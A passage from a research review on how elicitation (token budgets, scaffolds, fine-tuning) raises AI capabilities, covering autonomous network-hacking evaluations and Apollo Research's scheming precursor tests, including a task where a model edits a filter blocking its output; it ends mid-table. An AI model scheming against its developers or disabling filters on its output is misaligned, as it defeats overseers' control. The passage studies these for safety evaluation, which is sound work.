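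McFadyen and colleagues used budget curves for five models that had attempted both the exercises and a network called The Last Ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview. With larger token budgets, results on both rose for models that had not yet mastered the exercises. This is unusually direct evidence of simultaneous improvement, because the researchers changed one elicitation setting on the same models and measured both a precursor and something close to the dangerous capability. However, the evidence comes from a single network. The curves also count successes on the exercises but completed steps on the network, so they can't be used to tell which of the two gained more.

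A larger token budget also gives the model more chances to correct its mistakes. Even a small gain in reliability per step helps long attacks the most, as the 30-step illustration showed.

### Larger budgets and newer models on simulated networks

Mythos Preview's average progress through The Last Ones was still increasing at the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to keep increasing with more. The published result of 3 completions in 10 attempts is thus a lower bound even for that scaffold. AISI ran the oldest models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, only up to 10 million tokens, so those runs can't show whether the two models would have made progress with ten times as many.

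Differences between leading models often become clearer at large token budgets. McFadyen and colleagues cite this finding from Folkerts and colleagues (2026), whose work supplied the results on the simulated networks. A comparison at a small budget can make a new model look only slightly better than the last one, when the main difference is how much further it can get in a longer run.

Changes in the models have mattered at least as much. AISI reported that the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as many as the first version. Chance could explain that difference, but the newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete the industrial network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

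The sharpest contrast comes from Zero Energy, a harder network than The Last Ones, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

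A longer run or a better scaffold might have got GPT-5.6 Sol further, but going from no successes to success every time is a larger change than any AISI has reported from increasing the token budget alone. A developer who watched only for better elicitation of existing models would have missed the main source of progress on this test.

### A worked budget calculation

AISI found that each doubling of the token budget on the hacking exercises raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. To show why this matters for safety decisions, it described a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million.

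Going from 2 million to 50 million is a 25-fold increase, or log₂(25) ≈ 4.64 doublings. The gain of 25 points therefore works out at about 5.4 points per doubling. For a budget of B million tokens, the success rate in percent is

5 + 5.4 × log₂(B / 2).

At 5.4 points per doubling, another 20 points would take about 3.7 more doublings, which would raise the budget about 13-fold to roughly 650 million tokens.

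| Token budget | Success rate if the line holds |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% |
| 10 million | 17.5% |
| 50 million | 30% |
| 250 million | 42.5% |
| 650 million | 50% |

Each fivefold increase in the token budget adds 12.5 points. The first such gain takes 8 million extra tokens and the third takes 200 million, so an evaluator who stops at 50 million doesn't measure the gains that require the most tokens.

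The line can't be accurate at every token budget. It gives a negative success rate just below 1 million tokens and doesn't reach 100% until about 400 billion. Real curves may flatten long before that. They can also bend upwards, since a model that needs 30 million tokens for a network attack will score zero at every smaller budget and then start to succeed. Extending a line from runs with small budgets could therefore overestimate or underestimate the result at a large one.

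On the ability scale used earlier, a rise from 5% to 30% is a gain of 2.1 units, which matches the effect of OpenAI's post-training on GPT-4 and exceeds the 1.5-unit buffer in the numerical illustration of two thresholds. If a real model behaved this way and a developer tested it with 2 million tokens, a larger budget alone could raise its ability past both the alarm and the danger level. AISI chose the figures to explain the problem and did not measure them on a particular model.

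### Where more tokens stop helping

Hacking may be among the tasks that benefit most from larger budgets, because a model can run its attack and see whether it worked. McFadyen and colleagues also tested six models on five benchmarks from other fields, with budgets 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones. The model could submit up to 999 times. In some runs they told it whether each answer was correct, and in others only that they had saved the answer.

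Scores kept rising past the usual budgets on TerminalBench (command-line tasks), FrontierMath (research-level problems) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many academic subjects). AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions by doctors' criteria, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI attributes this to the models having no good way to check their answers.

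Telling models whether their answers were right made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench Pro. Some of the gain on the exam may come from this feedback, which is rare outside a test, since a model that learns its answer is wrong can try another. A model breaking into a computer gets such feedback automatically, but someone following a model's laboratory instructions learns whether they worked only after a slow experiment, if at all. The budget results for hacking are therefore weak evidence about biology.

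More computation can make a model perform worse. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, tested ten models on searching, coding, reasoning and using tools. They gave each model the full set of tools without telling it which kind of task it faced. When a model tried to finish, they told it to keep going until it had used up its budget. Most models improved at first and then levelled off or got worse, and some got worse from the start. On individual tasks, models often abandoned a correct answer as the task history grew.

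This conflicts less with the hacking results than it seems to. In McFadyen and colleagues' runs with feedback, an attempt ended at the first correct answer, so a larger budget could not lower the score. Li and colleagues started a new run at each budget and scored the final answer. In their main runs, they also let the history build up without condensing it. Their models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out before the November 2025 generation that AISI found much better at using long runs.

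Their results for repeated attempts are harder to dismiss. The chance of at least one correct attempt rose with the number of attempts, but the models often couldn't tell which attempt was correct. This hardly matters for a break-in, but it would make repeated attempts at a written plan much less useful.

METR found that quadrupling the tokens barely changed Claude Opus 4.5's result in Claude Code, which also suggests that the gains from extra tokens are limited outside hacking. AISI warns that the pattern may not hold for all software tasks. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) found diminishing returns and an eventual plateau among the models of every period studied, although on most benchmarks newer models could use more tokens before levelling off. The analysis mostly compares different models, so it is a less direct test than running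 one model at several budgets.

It does give a rough estimate of how many extra tokens can make up for less training compute. On a benchmark of difficult science questions, the best models in one group needed about 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that models trained with ten times as much compute reached with 111,000. That is about 14 times as many tokens, although Ruiloba Portilla describes the ratio as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be about 25 times. On either figure, a large enough increase in the token budget can substitute for a tenfold increase in training compute, until the smaller model's score stops improving.

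### What long runs cost

A single long run is affordable, but the cost adds up over many runs. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's hacking exercises cost about $10 per attempt on average and never more than $60, while Irregular's ranged from under $1 to nearly $100. At $10 each, five attempts at each of the 71 exercises in McFadyen and colleagues' study would cost about $3,500 for one model. Token budgets also keep growing. Some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, according to AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026), while faster release cycles leave less time to run them. AISI has built a tool that ends testing early once the estimate is precise or stable enough.

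Irregular suggests choosing the token budget by the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost is high when the budget is too small for the model to succeed, falls as larger budgets produce successes, and rises again when the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a good guide to what an attack would cost a criminal who wants value for money. It is less useful for judging the worst case, because an attacker who needs to succeed only once may be willing to pay for the rare successes that require a larger budget.

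### How falling prices outdate a result

A developer might reasonably ignore what a model can do with a token budget that no likely attacker could afford. That judgement can become outdated even if nobody discovers a new prompt, tool or scaffold, because falling token prices let attackers afford larger budgets. The old score remains correct for the budget at which it was measured.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a price of about $85 per 100 million tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. At that price, the 50-million-token run in the worked example costs about $43. If the price of running the same model fell to a quarter, $43 would buy 200 million tokens, and the hypothetical model's success rate would rise from 30% to about 41%. The cost of the 650-million-token run needed to reach 50% would fall from about $550 to $140.

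Prices have been falling much faster than that. Ruiloba Portilla cites Epoch AI's estimates, which range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. Ruiloba Portilla also finds a median fall of 73-fold a year in the cost of running a standard set of benchmarks, or 27-fold when averaged another way with one outlier removed. But this is the cost of running the cheapest model that reaches a given score, so part of the fall comes from new models replacing old ones. The price of running one fixed model probably falls more slowly, and only that price determines how soon that model's evaluation becomes outdated.

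New models still weaken the assumption that an attack is too expensive to worry about. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, performed about as well on AISI's hacking exercises as Opus 4.6 had four months earlier. On tasks that both always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the exercises and cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

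The savings were less useful on the simulated network. A run of 100 million tokens cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but the model made less progress than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the open models stalled because they lacked a particular hacking skill or because they could not stay on track during a long attack. It had made no special effort to elicit better performance from them.

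## Correlation studies: do precursor and dangerous capabilities rise together?

In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had similar precursor scores but different dangerous capabilities. The claim that precursor and dangerous capabilities rise together can mean that models better at precursor tasks are also better at dangerous ones, or that a single change in elicitation raises both abilities in one model. Barnett and Thiergart's argument about lost warnings depends on the second meaning, but most published data concern the first.

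In an invented example, models A, B and C succeed on 20%, 50% and 80% of precursor tasks and on 5%, 20% and 45% of dangerous ones. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.99, where 1 would mean that they fall on a straight line. Somebody then writes a new scaffold for model B.

| Effect of the scaffold on model B | Precursor score | Dangerous score | Correlation across A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
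| None | 50% | 20% | 0.99 |
| Raises the precursor only | 75% | 20% | 0.83 |
| Raises the dangerous capability only | 50% | 40% | 0.92 |
| Raises both | 75% | 40% | 1.00 |

The correlation stays high in every row, and the order of the models never changes. If a developer drew a line through the original scores and then saw model B reach 75% on the precursor, they would predict 40% on the dangerous tasks. That prediction is correct in the last row but twice the actual score in the second.

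### A general factor in model scores

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise as a general factor. Language models show it too. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 models on eight benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. The best single weighted sum of these scores captured nearly 80% of the variation between models, and two more sums, which emphasised reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports a similar pattern of strong positive correlations in preliminary results from 39 models and 14 benchmarks.

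Ruan and colleagues then used the simple benchmarks to predict how well models would perform as agents on multi-step tasks. A formula fitted to weaker models accurately predicted GPT-4's performance, with programming scores contributing much to the prediction. This is encouraging for precursor testing because results on short tests predicted performance on longer work, although only a few strong models were available to check the prediction.

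The study also found that asking a model to reason step by step raised its scores on school mathematics problems, and that results from weak models predicted how well stronger ones would do with and without this prompting. Models with more general knowledge and programming skill gained more, so a model's general ability partly determines how much an elicitation method helps it. But this does not show that a model that gains on mathematics also gains on other tasks.

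Later data also show strong correlations between benchmarks. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations, which are 1 when models rank in the same order on two tests and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Ho and colleagues compared their single capability number with METR's time horizons. It explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, while a typical individual benchmark explained 62%.

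The pattern extends to hazardous knowledge. *Safetywashing* (2024) compares models' general capability with their scores on WMDP, a set of questions about knowledge that could help someone carry out biological, chemical or computer attacks. The correlations were 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for hacking. (The paper reports them as negative because it scores models higher for knowing less.) Answering such questions is a precursor skill, so the result links one kind of precursor to general capability but does not show whether those models could help to build a weapon.

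These correlations probably overstate how closely scores rise together from one of a developer's models to the next. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test, so benchmarks that cover a long period correlate more highly. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from a 2019 version of GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5. Rankings can differ more between benchmarks when the models were released within a few months of each other.

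The cause of the general factor also matters, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that rise together because customers want them all and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, weaker pattern in its data that distinguishes Claude models from the rest. They are good at working as agents but worse at vision and advanced mathematics.

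If the contingent explanation is right, the general factor is a poor guide to what elicitation will do. The correlation between models would then reflect how developers spend their money, since a developer training a new model works on programming, biology and mathematics at once. Somebody who writes a hacking scaffold usually works only on hacking, and so would have no reason to expect gains in other fields.

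### Apollo Research's check on its own precursor tests

Even if there is a general factor, a particular precursor may not give warning of a particular danger. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) looks back at one such danger, scheming, in which a model covertly works against the aims of its developers or users. In May 2024, Apollo, which tests AI models for this kind of behaviour, built precursor tests of two skills that it considered necessary for scheming. In December it published tests of scheming itself, so it was possible to check whether the precursor tests would have predicted the results.

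The first precursor was the ability to reason about oneself. In one task, the model had to write an email containing a certain word, notice that a filter was blocking the word, and edit the filter. The second precursor was the ability to track what someone else knows. For example, a model might have to order supplies for a gender reveal party and delete the emails that would spoil the surprise. The scheming tests gave a model a goal, let it discover that its developers or users wanted something else, and recorded whether it resorted to deception or sabotage. Each task had easy, medium and hard versions, with fewer hints in the harder ones.

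Apollo ran every test 100 times on each of 22 models. Precursor scores correlated strongly with general capability (0.816). Scheming scores correlated with it much less strongly (0.412), and not to a statistically significant degree. General capability therefore accounted for about 67% of the variation in precursor scores but only 17% in scheming scores (the squares of the correlations).

The precursor scores were poor predictors of the scheming scores. Apollo looked for a precursor threshold that models cross before they reach a worrying score on the scheming tests, and tried 100 combinations of thresholds at each difficulty level. The combinations that missed few models were often close to trivial, such as those that counted only scheming scores above 0.85 as worrying. The easy precursor tests were somewhat useful, but the hard ones were useless or misleading. A precursor should also be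 easier than the ability it precedes, which was mostly true of the easy and medium tests but not the hard ones.

Apollo's explanation is that the hard precursor tasks depended on one unusual insight. To get past the filter without a hint, a model has to suspect that something is changing its output. Such interference almost never happens in ordinary use, so even very capable models didn't check for it and scored zero. A model can therefore fail the precursor test and still have the skills the dangerous task requires.

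The scheming tests also measured both what models could do and what they were inclined to do. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose unsafe actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and safe behaviour. If inclination determines part of the scheming score, a test of ability cannot predict that part. Apollo's result is therefore weaker evidence about hacking, where the score depends mostly on ability once a model stops refusing.

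Apollo's study also covered only 22 models, and correlations from small samples can be misleading. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a rank correlation between two safety benchmarks of −0.64 across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but +0.02 across 18. For Apollo's correlation of 0.412, a standard calculation puts the true value anywhere between about zero and 0.7. Apollo describes the work as a research note and warns against broad conclusions. It still judges the predictions clearly too unreliable for high-stakes decisions and recommends testing for the dangerous capability directly wherever possible.

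The hints provide limited evidence of how the same models perform with more help. Scores were higher in the easy version than in the medium one for 75.9% of precursor tasks and 55.3% of scheming tasks, and lower for only about 8% of each, so help tended to raise both. But Apollo wrote separate hints for each task, so this was not a single change in elicitation. Some of the scheming prompts also told the model to pursue its goal at all costs, which may have changed its inclination more than its ability.

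### One change of scaffold on several benchmarks

Answering the second question requires scores for the same model on several kinds of task, before and after one change. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide such scores for ordinary work in *Finding the Right Fit*. They ran five models in each of four scaffolds on TUA-Bench (general use of a command line), ALE-CLI (professional work such as finance and life science) and part of Terminal-Bench 4 (hard command-line tasks). The table shows how many points each model gained or lost when it moved from the OpenHands scaffold to PI, a leaner one.

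| Model | TUA-Bench | ALE-CLI | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +4.4 | +4.6 | +11.1 |
| Kimi K3 | +8.2 | +8.9 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +1.1 | −3.5 | +3.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | −9.3 | −3.9 | −9.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −7.0 | −2.9 | −27.0 |

GPT-6 Astra improved on all three benchmarks, while GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5 got worse on all three. For these models, the scaffold's effect carried over from one kind of work to another. But Claude's score fell by 7 points on TUA-Bench and by 27 on the harder Terminal-Bench 4, so a developer shouldn't judge the size of a change from an easier test.

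Other changes raised scores on some benchmarks and lowered them on others. Switching GPT-6 Astra from OpenHands to DeepSeek Harness raised its scores on TUA-Bench and Terminal-Bench 4 by about 3 points but lowered its ALE-CLI score by 5. The same switch lowered GLM-5.3's scores on TUA-Bench and ALE-CLI by about 6 points and raised its Terminal-Bench 4 score by 1.6. That gain is one extra task out of 63, so it could easily be luck.

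With five models and four scaffolds, there are 30 ways to switch one model between two scaffolds. In 15 of them, the scores on all three benchmarks moved in the same direction. If the scores had moved independently, this would have happened about seven or eight times. The 30 comparisons reuse the same scores, so they at best suggest that gains are partly shared across benchmarks and often limited to some of them.

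To find out why the scaffolds suited some models better than others, Li and colleagues read the models' attempts. Kimi K3 often left out a required part of the command for editing a file. OpenHands stops a run when a model repeats the same failing action, and this ended 48 of Kimi's runs. Another scaffold, openJiuwen, handled Kimi's errors better and gave the model its highest score on all three benchmarks, by 6 to 11 points. A model that mishandles its editing tool will do so in many kinds of task, so fixing this shared obstacle raises several abilities together.

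Even within one benchmark, this gain varied by subject. Compared with PI, openJiuwen raised Kimi's average by 24.8 points on ALE-CLI's life-science tasks and 12.0 points on business and finance, but lowered it by 2.3 points on computing and mathematics. An evaluator who compared the scaffolds only on computing tasks would have missed the largest gains.

The best scaffold also depended on the model. Claude led GPT-6 Astra by 8 points on Terminal-Bench 4 in OpenHands and trailed it by 30 in PI. *When Agents Fail* (2026) finds that changing the scaffold can reverse models' ranking on a benchmark. A scaffold that raised both a precursor and a harder skill in one model may not do the same in the next.

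### Stable rankings and unstable scores

Rankings sometimes stay the same when a change of scaffold changes the scores. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) tested whether a few tasks could stand in for a whole benchmark, using data from eight benchmarks and 33 scaffolds. Each agent was a combination of a model and a scaffold. Ndzomga excluded all the agents that used one scaffold, fitted a formula to the others, and used it to predict the excluded agents' scores on the full benchmark from their results on the selected tasks.

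With the best task-selection method for each benchmark, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.92. The predictions explained only 65% of the variation in the scores themselves, compared with 90% when Ndzomga set aside one agent at a time and the data used to fit the formula usually included that agent's scaffold. The selected tasks could still show which agents were better, but a given score on them no longer implied the same score on the whole benchmark.

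Ndzomga did not test a fixed set of models with different scaffolds, so the study doesn't measure how much a new scaffold improves any one model. It does suggest that a new scaffold often changes scores on the selected tasks and the rest by different amounts, which is consistent with a partly selective gain. This matters because safety decisions depend on the scores. If a developer uses a rule that 50% on the precursor corresponds to 20% on the dangerous task, a new scaffold can make the rule wrong even if every model keeps its rank. The problem is probably worse for real precursors, because Ndzomga's selected tasks were part of the benchmark they were used to predict.

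Results on individual tasks were also much less correlated than results on whole benchmarks. The average correlation between agents' results on two tasks from the same benchmark was between 0.03 and 0.30. These correlations are low partly because of chance, since most agents tried each task only once. But a dangerous-capability evaluation may consist of one or two simulated attacks, so the high correlations between averages over many tasks are a poor guide to how well a precursor will predict its result.

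*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) used nearly 30,000 attempts at tasks from nine benchmarks to estimate how much of the variation in scores came from models, scaffolds, tasks and combinations of these. It measures reliability as the share of the relevant variation that reflects real differences, so a ranking with a reliability of 1 would contain no noise. Rankings of particular combinations of model and scaffold were very reliable (0.935 to 0.994). When models were ranked by their average over scaffolds, reliability ranged from 0.148 to 0.841.

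They also estimated how similarly the same models would rank on the same tasks under two different scaffolds. Agreement ranged from 0.151 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.852 on one where agents reproduce scientific results. These figures are uncertain because most of the benchmarks had only two scaffolds. The lowest, for example, could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.58. Even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10.

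Their finding about individual tasks is more relevant to lost warnings. There was an 84% probability that scaffolds differed more than models in which tasks they helped with. Two scaffolds can therefore solve different tasks and still get the same total. Suppose two scaffolds each solve 10 of 20 tasks, but only the second solves the one closest to a real attack. A developer who compared the totals would see no improvement, although the dangerous ability had appeared.

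In a smaller experiment, the rankings did change. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, tested three models in the four scaffolds supplied with τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Changing the scaffold moved one model's average reward by up to 0.267. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold and came last in another. But each model attempted only 15 tasks per scaffold, once each, so the 0.267 difference amounts to four tasks, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

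Zhang and colleagues also show how a scaffold can raise scores by doing the work itself. In their own benchmark, an agent has to collect trade records from an unreliable database. The original scaffold retried failed requests and removed duplicates automatically, and on one task all seven models got perfect scores. When the models had to do these steps themselves, four still got perfect scores, GPT-4o fell to 0.4 and the other two scored zero. Such gains extend only to tasks whose difficult steps the scaffold's author has anticipated. They still count as a danger, because an attacker benefits whether the model or the scaffold does the work.

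The average effect of scaffolds can be small even when they matter a lot in particular cases. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimates that the gap between the best and worst of eight models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst of four scaffolds. Its statistical model gives each scaffold a single effect across all benchmarks, so a scaffold that raised scores by 20 points on one benchmark and lowered them by 20 on another would appear to have no effect. *Harness-Bench* estimates how well individual models and scaffolds suit each other and finds effects of several points, but some of these depend on which other models are in the comparison. One model's estimated advantage in a scaffold called Goose fell from 4.6 points to 1.9 when the analysis left out one other model.

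Whether a new method raises precursor and dangerous capabilities together seems to depend on the obstacle it removes. Malformed commands and lost notes can ruin almost any long task, so a scaffold that fixes them should help widely. A tool for one kind of problem should help less widely, although Naptime's debugger and other tools raised scores on both families of Meta's exploitation tests. Extra tokens helped more with hacking, where a model can check its work, than on HealthBench. The obstacle also varies by model. On GAIA, a scaffold that worked well with Gemini did badly with Claude Haiku.

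### Signs that appear before the ability

If precursor scores are unreliable, evaluators might turn to fine-tuning, which can provide an earlier sign of the dangerous ability itself. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied abilities that seem to appear suddenly, with models scoring no better than chance until they reach a certain level of training. They took small open models at many stages of training and fine-tuned each one on the task in question. On both school mathematics and a broad test of knowledge, the fine-tuned models began to improve earlier in training than models given only a few examples in the prompt. More fine-tuning data moved this point earlier still.

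Snell and colleagues turned this into a forecast. They measure a model's stage of training by its loss L, the error it makes when predicting text, which falls as training goes on. Performance stays at chance until the loss drops below a point E and then rises in a straight line:

performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the score by chance and A is the rate of improvement. With D fine-tuning examples, the point where the ability appears is E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C, where k, α and C come from fitting the curve to the data. Setting D to the small number of examples in a prompt predicts when the ability will appear without fine-tuning. In some cases, this worked using only models trained with a quarter of the compute needed for the ability to appear.

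The finding matters to safety evaluators because a model that scores at chance on a dangerous task may be able to do it after fine-tuning, which would make the original result outdated. Evaluators can check for this by fine-tuning the model first, which also helps them estimate when later models will be able to do the task without fine-tuning. A fourfold margin in compute is useful only if better scaffolds and other improvements don't use it up before the next test.

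The method has limits for dangerous capabilities. It needs training examples of the task, and a model at an early enough stage still performs at chance after fine-tuning. The validation used four standard benchmarks, none of which tests a dangerous capability. The researchers also trained models separately for each task, so they did not test whether fine-tuning on a precursor would bring out a harder ability.

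A second approach is to measure the precursor inside the model. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* trained 30 very small models with identical settings but different random starting points. The target ability was continuing a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text, and the precursor was a circuit that attends to the previous token. The ability appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. The circuit crossed its alarm threshold a median of 975 steps earlier, which is about 15% of the training run. The models whose circuits formed first were almost always the first to gain the ability. A rule based on the training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

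The study also checked for false alarms by training models that could never gain the ability. In ten runs on text without repeated sequences, the circuit never set off the alarm. The next test used an artificial "trap" language in which looking at the previous token was useful for another reason. There, the circuit formed in all ten models that could not gain the ability, causing a false alarm each time. Requiring early signs of the behaviour as well as the circuit removed the false alarms and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps in the models that did gain the ability.

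Even a precursor that is part of the mechanism behind an ability can therefore develop for an unrelated reason. Apollo's hard tests had the opposite problem, because models could fail them and still have the skills that mattered. The circuit study could measure false alarms only because researchers could train models that were certain never to gain the ability. Developers of the largest models have no such models to compare against, and for most dangerous capabilities nobody knows which circuit to look for.

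### The missing experiment

The most direct test of whether precursor and dangerous capabilities rise together would run several elicitation methods on one frozen model, with precursor tasks paired with dangerous ones. Nobody seems to have published this experiment. AISI's token-budget tests included both kinds of task, but they varied only the budget and used a single network. Li and colleagues varied the scaffold across a complete grid, but all their tasks were harmless.

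An experiment could pair hacking exercises with simulated networks that require the same skills. Researchers would keep the model's weights fixed and compare a minimal scaffold, a strong general one and one designed for hacking, each with a small and a large token budget. Both kinds of task would need the same measure of success and enough room for scores to rise or fall. Unrelated tasks, such as planning laboratory work, would show whether a method had improved only the model's hacking or its performance in general. Fine-tuning would need a separate comparison because it changes the weights.

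In the invented example, Model B's rise from 50% to 75% on the precursor is a gain of 1.1 units on the ability scale used earlier. If the dangerous capability rose by the same amount, success on the simulated attack would go from 20% to 43%, but if only the precursor improved, it would stay at 20%. The researchers would need about 63 attempts with each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise to 43% at the usual level of statistical significance. AISI's published results for the leading models on its networks are based on about ten attempts.

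AISI gave a price of $85 per 100 million tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so 126 attempts that each used 100 million tokens would cost a little under $11,000. Those attempts would compare two methods on one model and one network. Since the best scaffold differs from model to model, the researchers would have to repeat the comparison on several models, and on more than one network, before a developer could use the result to set a safety buffer.

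## Survey estimates of the gains and the margins left in safety rules

Without such an experiment, developers have had to set safety buffers from rougher estimates. Some have measured the buffer in training compute, which they control and can plan in advance. But researchers usually report elicitation gains as test scores, and developers can't tell from the scores how much of a compute buffer the gains use up.

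### Converting gains into training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, expressed such gains in a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. They reviewed published post-training enhancements and sorted them into five types. Tool enhancements teach a model to use tools such as a web browser. Prompting enhancements change the request, for instance by adding solved examples. Scaffolding enhancements organise the model's reasoning and pass information between copies of it. Solution-choice enhancements generate many answers and pick one. Data enhancements produce better fine-tuning data.

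Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p, and an enhancement raises its score to p*. If a model without the enhancement would need compute C′ to reach p*, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. The definition assumes that developers train both models as efficiently as possible, so C and C′ are the smallest amounts of compute that reach p and p* without the enhancement.

One of the paper's examples is Toolformer, a version of the open model GPT-J that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. Training GPT-J took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations, while training the much larger GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³. Toolformer outscored GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates. The ratio of the two training runs is

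3.1 × 10²³ / (1.5 × 10²²) ≈ 20.7,

so the tools were worth more than 20 times the training compute on those questions. The fine-tuning took about 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly 0.1% of the original training. On another set of questions the gain was more than 7. Translation didn't improve significantly, even though one of the tools was a translation system.

Where the published scores allowed it, Davidson and colleagues instead estimated the gain from how scores rose with training compute. In one mathematics study, about 200 times more training compute raised the success rate by 20 points, from 52% to 72%. A better way of training the program that checks the model's answers raised it by 8 points. If each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, the better checker improved the success rate as much as multiplying training compute by about 8 (200^(8/20) ≈ 8).

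| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on three kinds of question | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | About 9 on several benchmarks | None | Up to 10 times |
| Scaffolding | An agent that tries and rates different courses of action | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times |
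| Solution choice | A trained checker picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Fine-tuning on the model's own checked solutions | Over 22 on programming puzzles | 0.04% | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. Many of these figures are lower bounds, so 5 to 20 is not necessarily the typical range. Fine-tuning usually used less than 1% of the original training compute, so far more people can afford to enhance a leading model than to train one. GPT-4's training compute cost an estimated $50 million, of which 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000, excluding labor.

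### Why the conversion is uncertain

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any single estimate. Toolformer and GPT-3 come from different model families, so tools may not explain all of the difference between them. In other comparisons, the larger model had too little training for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it is and inflated the estimated gain from the enhancement. The gain from step-by-step reasoning was smaller when they recalculated it with newer models.

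A large gain can also mean that more training compute hardly helps on that test. On one benchmark, fine-tuning on carefully cleaned mathematical texts and taking the most common of many answers was estimated to be worth 1.2 million times the training compute. The paper treats such figures as a sign that the assumed trend between compute and performance no longer holds. Gains can't be converted into compute when the model cannot attempt the task without the added technique, which rules out many of the agent tasks that matter most for dangerous capabilities. Researchers may also choose benchmarks on which their new technique does well.

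Gains from different enhancements may not multiply. Two techniques that each give a fivefold gain would give a 25-fold gain together only if neither made the other less useful. Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish, but they had too little data to check.

The survey is good evidence that some gains are large, but weak evidence that precursor and dangerous capabilities rise together, mainly because each figure applies to particular benchmarks. A calculator helps a model only with arithmetic, whereas more training compute tends to improve it at most things.

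The figures are also old, and several of the techniques have since become a normal part of how developers train and test models, so a competent evaluator in 2026 already gets much of the gain. When METR improved a GPT-4 agent that was already competent, its success rate rose by only 8 percentage points.

### Forecasts for weak and strong elicitation

The value of better elicitation can also be expressed as an amount of time. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench, and on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. They first projected the strongest models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and then converted those ratings into benchmark scores with an S-shaped curve.

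One forecast used results from 17 models in a simple scaffold built for the study, and another also included the best public results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one.

| Forecast | Simple scaffold | Best public elicitation |
|---|---|---|
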